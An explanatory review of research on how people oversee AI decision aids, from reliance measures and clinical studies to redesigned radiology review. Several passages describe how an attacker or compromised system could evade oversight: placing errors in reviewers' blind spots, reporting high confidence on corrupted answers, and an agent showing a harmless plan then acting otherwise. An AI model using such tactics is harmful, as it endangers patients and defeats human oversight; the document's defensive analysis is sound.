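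Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, go a step further by asking what people would have decided without the advice. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and may then change their answer. This gives two measures of appropriate reliance:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
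- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. The measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or thought the same, so relative self-reliance is usually higher than the catch rate. If radiologists were initially right about half of the scans that the tool gets wrong, and kept their answer in 72% of those, they would catch 36% of the tool's errors. They would miss 14% because they switched from the right answer to the tool's, and 50% because they had made the same mistake themselves.

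An attacker can exploit radiologists who abandon correct answers as well as those who would have missed the bleed anyway. The first group needs help holding on to their own judgement, while the second needs better evidence or more skill.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They chose the cases so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. These participants' accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% afterwards, a small drop that was not statistically significant. Like the hospital with the 70% accurate tool, they did better than the AI but slightly worse than they had done on their own.

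The measures require people to decide before they see the advice, and deciding first may make them less likely to follow it. A radiologist who normally opens a scan with the draft report already attached may therefore be worse at rejecting wrong advice than their test score suggests.

### When an attacker chooses the errors

Everything so far treats the AI's errors as accidents, which reviewers catch at their average rate. An attacker can choose which recommendations to corrupt.

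Return to the tool that is 95% accurate, where review leaves 585 errors in 10,000 scans. Suppose an attacker turns 50 correct recommendations into wrong ones, in cases where the radiologists catch only 10% of errors. The radiologists catch five, and 45 succeed. Total errors rise to about 629, so the error rate goes from 5.85% to about 6.3%. (The total is not quite 630 because the radiologists would have wrongly overridden one or two of those 50 anyway.)

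Almost nothing the hospital might monitor would look unusual. The tool's accuracy would fall by half a percentage point. The number of overrides would rise from 485 to about 489, which limits what the hospital could learn from override records alone. Even if the hospital later learned the right answer for every scan, it could easily mistake the attack's roughly 44 extra errors for chance, because the total number of errors has a standard deviation of about 23 if the cases are independent.

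The harm could increase much more than the error rate. Suppose that 100 of the original 585 errors were missed bleeds and the others were false alarms. If the attacker's 50 changes all hide bleeding, missed bleeds rise to about 144, an increase of more than 40%, while total errors rise by 7%.

Part of the attacker's advantage comes from concentrating errors where reviewers are weak. A catch rate of 40% could be an average of 70% for obvious bleeds and 10% for subtle ones. If the attacker places all 50 extra errors among subtle bleeds, about 45 get through, compared with about 30 if the errors fall at random. In the previous section's mammography experiment, experience gave radiologists no clear advantage against errors of omission, so hidden findings are a plausible weak spot. The catch rate may be even lower than 10% if the radiologist sees the same false scan as the tool.

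Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no recognisable pattern, from systematic errors, which people may learn to spot. Errors chosen by an attacker are systematic, because the attacker selected them for a reason. But reviewers won't have learned the pattern from the tool's past mistakes, and the attacker has reason to choose one they will overlook. The pattern may become obvious once someone knows what the affected cases have in common. That could help a later investigation, but it is unlikely to help a radiologist reading one scan.

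A compromised model can also give every radiologist who uses it the same kind of wrong recommendation at once, whereas a tired radiologist's mistakes affect only the scans she reads. If 20 hospitals of the same size shared the model, 45 successful errors would become 900. An attack on one hospital's archive would not spread this way. An ordinary faulty update could, but a deliberate attacker can also choose the timing.

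A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each catch 10% of errors would together catch 19% if they judged independently, but the second adds almost nothing if the same draft misleads both in the same cases. Working in pairs made no significant difference in Skitka's flight experiment, which is a reason not to assume that reviewers judge independently.

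An attacker could do more damage by making a sound tool fail conspicuously until the hospital abandons it. The error rate would then rise from 5.85% to 12%, the rate for radiologists working without the tool. That is 615 extra errors per 10,000 scans, about fourteen times as many as the hidden attack caused. Even if the hospital kept the tool, a rise in the false override rate from 3% to about 9.5% would be enough to remove its whole benefit over unaided work, given a catch rate of 40%.

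This makes it hard to judge how to respond to a suspicious error. Abandoning a tool that is still 95% accurate doubles the error rate, while keeping one that has fallen to 70% leaves patients worse off than if radiologists worked unaided. In the example, reviewed decisions are as accurate as those of people working alone when the tool is 84.2% accurate, but the hospital doesn't know whether the tool is now above or below that level.

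### Where the formula depends on evidence

The final error rate and the break-even accuracy follow by arithmetic from the accuracy and the two override rates. So does the fact that a 10% catch rate lets 45 out of 50 errors through. But it takes evidence to establish whether any real group of reviewers has a 40% catch rate or a blind spot where it falls to 10%, whether an attacker could find that blind spot, and whether staff would abandon a sound system after a few visible failures.

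The example's least realistic assumption is that the catch rate stays at 40% when the AI's accuracy changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people relied too much on highly capable AI agents and too little on weaker ones. Radiologists who noticed that the tool had become unreliable would probably override more of its recommendations, both wrong and correct. If they didn't notice, they would have no reason to change their behavior, so a fixed rate would be more realistic. In an experiment described in the next section, physicians also corrected only some of a failing system's errors.

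The catch rate also depends on how the system presents its recommendations. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. A new feature could therefore improve the accuracy of a hospital's radiologists while leaving the hospital less protected against a compromised tool.

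There is much less evidence about attackers than about reviewers. The 2024 meta-analysis did not separate experiments by whether someone had chosen the AI's errors to defeat the reviewer, so its averages may well overstate how well review works under attack. The mammography results show that catch rates can differ greatly between reviewers given the same wrong advice, so planning around an average is risky. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, a hospital should use the formula with its lowest catch rate for any important kind of case.

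## Whether professionals notice that a trusted system has gone wrong

Studies of physicians and child-welfare workers suggest that professionals often correct an AI system's individual errors without realising that the system has changed. A radiologist could correct three AI-drafted reports in a week, assume each error was ordinary, and never suspect that someone had tampered with the tool.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

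Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether professionals notice when a trusted system goes wrong. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents (recently qualified doctors working under supervision), and 11 were experienced doctors.

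The researchers told everyone that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in earlier tests. In fact, they had chosen which of its recommendations would be wrong. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also played the sound from one recording while showing the visual trace of another, as a further clue that something was broken.

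Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, and it let the researchers measure how well this group did without the AI.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first ten cases and 58% correct in the last ten. The unaided answers showed no significant decline, so the later recordings weren't simply harder. Participants never passed both tests of successful review. In the first ten cases they did worse than the AI alone, and in the other thirty they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided.

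The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the share of those errors that people caught. Anyone who had realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer every time.

Judging first did not help. In the last ten cases, participants who judged first gave correct final answers 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Every answer the judge-first group changed to match the AI in those cases went from right to wrong. The researchers had predicted that judging first would improve accuracy. With 24 people in each group, the study is too small to conclude that judging first does harm.

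After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. The second figure may overstate how many noticed, since the question hints at a change.

Trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. Participants' confidence in their final answers fell by about the same amount, from 3.39 to 3.04. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers had dropped significantly by the third set of ten, although they were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth set. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement before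 they questioned the AI's.

The paper lists several limits, which could bias the results in different directions. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. A doctor on a ward would have more evidence against a wrong recommendation, but also less time and more distractions. The decline was steep and ended in total failure, while real faults may be subtler or come and go, which would make them harder to spot. Everyone went through the four stages in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. In the last ten cases, the experiment can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched sound and picture.

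### Why a disagreement looks like one's own mistake

Participants in the study by Schlicker and colleagues received no feedback on the correct answers. Apart from the mismatch at the end, their main clue was that they kept disagreeing with the AI. A short calculation shows that this clue is weaker than it seems.

Let *h* be the person's unaided accuracy and *a* the AI's accuracy, and suppose that their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

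disagreement rate = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a

A physician who is right 80% of the time will disagree with an AI that has its advertised accuracy of 96% in about two cases out of ten (22.4%). If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree in about four cases out of ten, and at 50%, in five. The physician therefore has to notice a rise from two disagreements in ten to four or five, in a task where some disagreement is normal.

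The physician also has to decide who is at fault in a disagreement. The share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong is h(1 − a) divided by the disagreement rate. For an AI that is 96% accurate, this is 0.032/0.224, or one in seven, so a physician who believes the advertised figure should expect to be the one at fault in six disagreements out of seven. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the AI is at fault in four disagreements out of five, but the physician sees the same thing on the screen.

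Repeated disagreement with the AI should eventually convince the physician that it has failed, but this takes longer when the AI has a strong record. Five disagreements in ten cases are about six times as likely with an AI that is 50% accurate as with one that is 96% accurate. If the physician initially put the chance of failure at one in a thousand, those ten cases would raise it only to about six in a thousand. Some of the participants' slowness may therefore have been a sensible response to what the researchers had told them. This explanation is much weaker for the last ten cases, in which an 80% accurate physician would disagree with the AI about eight times.

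A hidden attack may not produce even this signal. In the previous section's example, an attacker corrupts 50 recommendations out of 10,000. Radiologists who are right about 88% of scans on their own would normally disagree with a 95% accurate tool about 1,580 times, and the attack could add at most 50 disagreements. It could even reduce the total if the attacker hides only bleeds that the radiologists would have missed anyway, because the tool would then agree with them where it would otherwise have corrected them. To them, the tool would seem to be working slightly better than before.

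### When outcomes show that the AI is wrong

Doctors sometimes get feedback, because they find out whether their patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether physicians would use this feedback to discover that an AI was wrong. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed data from 105 participants in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

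Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery did not depend on the label in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless.

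At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Measure | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
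| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled as sensitive, and afterwards believed that the drug worked better for those patients. The same team had earlier found this pattern among ordinary internet users. In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitude to AI and their opinion of this AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

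Following the labels also produced evidence that seemed to support them, which can happen whenever an AI influences treatment. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would think the labels were right, although the gap came entirely from the physician's own choices about whom to treat. To find the mistake, the physician would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

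Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these physicians whether the AI was validated or experimental. The researchers argue, however, that the physicians' ratings should still have followed the recovery rates they had just seen.

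That reply is stronger for the second experiment. In the first, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. The difference in recovery rates between groups that small has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a careful physician could not have ruled out a moderate difference. In the second experiment, the physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective, which small numbers are unlikely to explain. But every participant saw AI labels, so the experiment can't show how much of their belief in the drug came from the AI and how much from people's tendency to overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

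The labels were also wrong from the first patient onwards, so neither experiment tested whether physicians notice when a system that used to be right goes wrong. Schlicker and colleagues did test that, but their participants had only ten good cases in which to build trust, whereas a hospital's staff might have had eleven months.

The longer people rely on an AI, the worse they may become at noticing its errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Spatola's own research on this. People who received direct answers came to rely on the AI more over time than people whose AI supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is a policy commentary and gives no sample size, task or error rates. Its claim fits the other evidence,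 but it is unclear how large the effect is or whether it applies to experienced professionals.

### A fault in a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

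The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool sometimes calculated a score from incomplete information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

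Workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Where the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about the same share of cases however low the displayed score was. The outcomes of the investigations suggest that they chose well. In the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for 15% of the other investigated families.

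The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, a modest difference. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. The workers therefore did better with the more dangerous kind of error, since a score that is too low can leave a child in danger, while one that is too high leads to an unnecessary investigation.

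Several things could explain why the call workers did better than the physicians.

Their other evidence was intact. They had heard the call, and they could open the administrative records, which held the correct history even when the tool was reading zeros. In the heart-sound experiment, participants had very little evidence besides the recording.

The county had trained its workers before the tool existed, so they also knew how to do the job without it. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, 46% of participants had no professional experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they don't have the data to tell.

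The county also meant the score to be one consideration among several, so departing from it was a normal part of a call worker's job. The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have persuaded them to stop looking at the original records.

The data cannot separate these explanations, because all the workers had the records, the discretion and the unexplained score at the same time. Comparing the workers with the physicians doesn't help much, since the two studies also differ in the task, the stakes and the size of the errors. It is also unclear whether the call workers ever had a long period of correct scores in which to build trust. Differences in evidence are the easiest explanation to connect to the result, because a worker can't correct for a missing family history without another way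 of learning about it. Experience and discretion may have determined whether workers used what they knew.

The study doesn't show that anyone on the hotline noticed the fault. A worker who sent out an investigator because a call sounded alarming would produce the same figures without suspecting the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues write as though the workers had not detected the fault, since they speculate about what might have led the workers to detect it. Similarly, participants in the heart-sound experiment overrode more than half of the wrong recommendations at the end, but few reported that the AI had deteriorated.

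Organisations often depend on front-line staff to report that a system is faulty. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, which covers an Australian health district, members of the clinical informatics team said that errors caused by their software were hard to find unless clinicians reported them. One interviewee said, "you don't have anything that can alert you". If clinicians correct the errors they see without reporting them, the people who could repair the software may never hear of them.

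Malfunctions can also go unnoticed in older decision-support software, which issues alerts and reminders to clinicians. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* cites a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, which found signs that malfunctions are widespread and that existing checks don't catch them before they reach users. According to *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, faults that suppress alerts can go undetected for long periods.

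### When the failure is deliberate

In all of these studies, researchers staged the malfunctions or errors. No field study appears to have examined how professionals respond when someone has attacked their AI adviser.

Some experiments come close to testing whether professionals notice that a trusted system has gone wrong. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* asked five breast radiologists to identify mammograms that had been altered to insert or remove signs of cancer. The radiologists were looking for tampering and did not have to make a diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether they would have become suspicious during ordinary work.

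Aviation offers a better test, although the systems involved don't use AI. In *A View from the Cockpit*, 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator while researchers attacked three of its safety systems. When a false terrain warning sounded on the first approach, 20 pilots abandoned the landing, as their training required. On the next approach, only one of those 20 did so again, while eight landed despite the warning and 11 switched the system off.

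Pilots took longer to deal with false collision warnings. Most recognised that the other aircraft weren't real, partly because some of them would expect at most one such warning a year. Even so, those who reduced the system's alerts had first followed an average of more than four false instructions. Of the 30 pilots, 26 eventually reduced the alerts or switched the system off.

The third attack gave pilots a false descent path to the runway and set off no alarm. Everything looked normal at first, and many pilots found the problem hard to identify until they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. The 26 pilots who abandoned the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown.

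Pilots noticed these attacks much more readily than the physicians noticed the failing AI. The pilots knew how often a genuine warning should occur, and they could look out of the window. The radiologist in the attacked hospital would have neither advantage, since a hidden bleed triggers no warning and the scan may be her only view of the patient's brain.

Airline crews now face real attacks like this, in which false satellite signals give an aircraft the wrong position. The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) reports 983 such incidents involving Dutch pilots in the first ten months of 2024. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency EASA, still lists misleading positions and faulty terrain warnings among the effects. A document from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, warns that a receiver can still hold false data after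 an attack, even when it looks normal to the crew.

These reports of GPS spoofing describe what crews experience but don't measure how often they detect an attack. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) describes a survey in which about 70% of nearly 2,000 crew members rated their concern about spoofing's effect on flight safety as very high or extreme. OpsGroup, the aviation group behind the survey, also reported an "astounding" number of false terrain alerts and said that crews were coming to treat the risk as normal.

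Coen George, vice-president of the Dutch airline pilots' association, told The Irish Times that pilots who get used to discounting fake warnings may dismiss a real one.

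## Designing the review so that people form their own judgement

Reviewers often fail to notice that a system has gone wrong, so researchers have tried redesigning the review to make people examine the evidence for themselves. Some of these designs help reviewers catch more errors, but none brings their judgement close to what it would have been without the AI.

### Judging first, waiting and asking

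Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting a recommendation on sight. It began in medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, pause before a diagnosis or have to consider an alternative, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). With an AI, the reviewer may have to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it or ask for it. Each version gives the reviewer a chance to form their own view first and then compare it with the recommendation.

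*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. A comparison group had no AI.

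The table shows which ingredient people picked when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the AI | Picked another wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

Cognitive forcing raised the share of wrong AI recommendations that people overrode from about 36% to 52%, but only about half of those overrides led to the right ingredient. People without the AI still did much better on the same meals.

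Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about as often with cognitive forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was right about three meals in four, these figures imply that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Cognitive forcing looks more worthwhile if the system may be compromised. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 47% of the time with cognitive forcing and 40% without it.

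Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three versions, so their experiment can't show whether judging first works better than a delay. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the whole task, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

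In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested in isolation the effect of having people judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's assessment fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half of the participants gave their judgement before they saw the assessment, and the rest gave it afterwards.

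In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right before they saw the AI's assessment, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But once the judge-first group saw the assessment and could confirm or modify it, only 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the AI first at the same step. That difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and no ambiguous testimony. The AI was wrong in three of the cases, and 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right after seeing the assessment, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI first.

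Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment. The others who answered wrongly rejected it but chose "medium", including 32 of the 74 who had judged first. Romeo and Conti's review reports that people who saw the AI first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong, but Agudo and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement. The groups differed in the accuracy of the judgements people made on their own.

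The heart-sound experiment also found no benefit to the final decision from judging first, making it the second of the three experiments with that result. The gain in the meal experiment comes from three pooled designs, and judging first may have contributed only part of it. It is still unclear why cognitive forcing helped with meals but not with defendants or heart sounds.

Expertise doesn't explain the pattern, because the meal and courtroom experiments both used lay people and got different results. Training doesn't seem to make advice on request safer either. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, when an AI's score was off by more than three points, radiology residents' scores were off by an average of 2.88 points if they had to ask for the AI's score and 2.75 if it was built into the process. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) write in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic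 accuracy in clinical decision-making* that the effect of AI advice relative to human factors, such as experience, is poorly understood.

The AI's stated accuracy may have mattered more. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had reason to side with an AI they believed was 96% accurate. Judging first would then show them the disagreement but give them no reason to trust their own answer. But Agudo and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and many still abandoned correct answers.

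The task is the most likely explanation. Someone who disagreed with the AI about a meal could look at the picture again and see food the AI had missed, whereas a physician who replayed a heart sound would hear the same ambiguous sound. The courtroom cases fit this explanation less well because the testimony was clear, but people could compromise by choosing "medium", which was impossible with an ingredient. None of the three experiments varied how easily people could settle a disagreement, so this is a conjecture.

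### Stating the error rate

How an organisation describes an AI's accuracy can affect how people use it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. People followed fewer of its wrong suggestions when the instructions emphasised that it was wrong 20% of the time than when they emphasised that it was right 80% of the time.

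A general warning about AI errors had much less effect in a later experiment. Vicente and Matute report that warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people working without the AI. After the researchers took the AI away, error rates on the same type of sample were 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants, and 6% for people who had never used the AI.

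Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation can offer less protection if a compromise lasts a long time. If a corrupted tool missed the same kind of bleed for months, the hospital's radiologists might learn to overlook it too, and they would then repeat the tool's error even when they read the scan first.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation helps a reviewer when it points to something they can check for themselves. "Possible bleeding on the left side, image 14" shows the radiologist where to look. "The pattern is consistent with a normal scan" may sound just as well informed, but it gives her nothing specific to check. This favours an attacker who hides bleeding, because a tool that reports no bleed has no finding to point to.

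People may also ignore the part of an explanation that would expose the AI's error. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could have found the missing one by comparing the list with the picture. It also gave figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour, which could help someone choose a replacement but not check whether the AI had identified the right ingredient. When the AI had identified the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown this explanation rarely found the right one.

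*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 participants, found that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones.

A more attractive explanation can raise trust without improving decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with an AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how much the doctors trusted the AI, and they trusted highlighted text the most. It also affected how long they took and how demanding they found the work, but had no significant effect on accuracy.

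The doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so there was little room for a better format to help. They also had up to 90 seconds to study each case before seeing the AI's diagnosis, which may have protected them whatever the format.

### Confidence, selective review and raw evidence

A confidence score is supposed to show reviewers which recommendations need the most attention. One design in the meal experiment added the AI's confidence to the explanation whenever the AI was uncertain, but this made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

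An organisation can also use confidence to decide which cases a person sees. *Sonus Health* (2026) describes software that listens for heart murmurs in smartphone recordings of animals. It leaves about 30% of recordings to a vet because its models disagree about them. This lets it reach 97.9% for both precision (the share of reported murmurs that are real) and specificity (the share of murmur-free recordings that it classifies correctly).

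Selective review depends on trustworthy confidence scores. A compromised system could report high confidence in the answers that the attacker has corrupted. In the earlier example, an attacker corrupted 50 recommendations out of 10,000, and radiologists who read every scan caught five of them. If the hospital sent its radiologists only low-confidence scans, and all 50 corrupted recommendations had high scores, the radiologists would catch none. An attacker who controlled only the display could similarly mislead a radiologist by changing the score on her screen.

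Random checks restore some protection, provided that the AI system doesn't choose the sample. Suppose the hospital also sends radiologists a random 5% of the high-confidence scans. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50 corrupted cases is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But a radiologist still has to spot the error. If radiologists catch 10% of the errors they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 22% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). Even then, most of the 50 errors would get through, so the sample is useful mainly because it might prompt an investigation.

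*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives an example in which one AI writes clinical notes and another, the judge, scores them. Clinicians who audit a random sample of the notes might find that a growing share lack follow-up instructions even though the judge's scores hold steady. However, according to the paper, growing disagreement between clinicians and the judge can also come from a change in the mix of patients.

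A hospital shouldn't assume that its reviewers will at least stop the biggest errors. *Putting a human in the loop* reports that people supervising an algorithm adjusted 60% of its recommendations with large errors and 64% of those with small ones. When they intervened, they made smaller changes to the recommendations furthest from the truth.

Links to raw evidence make checking easier. A loan officer could click on an applicant's stated income to open the payslip, and a radiologist could click on a finding to open the relevant images. Such links could encourage reviewers to check more often, though none of these experiments isolated the links' effect.

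Links to evidence have two weaknesses if an attacker has compromised the system. They lead only to evidence the system has selected, so a radiologist who opened just the linked images could miss a bleed elsewhere in the scan. Reviewers who follow the links also can't tell whether the evidence is false unless they can compare it with a separate data source.

### Supporting people who oversee AI agents

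These measures are harder to apply to an AI agent, because the reviewer has to follow a long series of actions instead of judging one answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention and gradually lose their understanding of the work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop: if developers treat tired people's approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

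The paper proposes many remedies but contains no experiment of its own. The table groups the main ones by the evidence for them.

| Proposal | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view first, or choose when to see the AI's output | Prevents anchoring | Tested on single recommendations, with the mixed results above |
| The system asks what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, or requires verification before a consequential action | Makes the reviewer think at important moments | Related research cited, but no results for agents |
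| The organisation limits what the agent may do without approval, groups related actions for review and automates routine checks | Saves attention for decisions that need judgement | No test results given |
| The organisation tracks review times and override rates, and plants known errors | Reveals fading attention | Draws on earlier research, including a study of clinical alerts, but no results for agents |
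| The organisation tracks whether reviewers seek more evidence as the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style changes as they tire | Reveals fading attention and agents that adapt to it | New in the paper and untested there |
| Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and practise without AI | Prevents fatigue and preserves skill | Draws on earlier research on automation, but no results for agents |
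| Reviewers have relevant expertise, no stake in approval and no volume targets | Makes careful review worthwhile | Follows the conceptual argument of Sterz and colleagues |

Even the tested proposals may work differently in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

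Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors don't depend on a reviewer's judgement, so they keep working when it is failing. That is a good reason to combine them with cognitive forcing, which does depend on the reviewer's judgement. The researchers also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a metric can lose its value once people work towards it.

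Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan. A compromised agent could present a harmless plan and then do something else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions, which would reveal the difference as long as the agent can't alter the logs.

### A redesigned screen for reading scans

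At the hospital, each scan currently opens with a draft report attached. The design below withholds the draft until the radiologist has given their own answer. It combines several of the measures above, but the combination is untested.

| Step | What the radiologist sees | What she does | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole scan, the patient's history and the reason for the scan, with no AI rating, highlighting or draft | Chooses "bleeding", "no bleeding" or "unsure", and marks any bleed | Her first answer, the time taken and the images she opened |
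| 2 | The tool's answer, links to any images it flagged, and its error rate at the last independent audit, such as "wrong in about 1 scan in 20" | Looks again at any region where she and the tool differ | Exactly what the screen displayed, and the version of the tool |
| 3 | Both answers side by side, with neither selected in advance | Keeps her answer, changes it or asks for a second reading | Her final answer and, if she and the tool disagreed, a brief reason |
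| 4 | For second readings and a random sample of other cases, a colleague sees only what the first radiologist saw in step 1 | The colleague gives an independent answer | The colleague's answer and how the two radiologists settled any difference |

The queue also needs to change. The tool moves likely bleeds to the top, so a radiologist could guess its answer from a patient's place in the queue. The hospital could keep the early warning but mix other scans in among the urgent ones, without showing why each scan is there. This would slightly delay some urgent cases.

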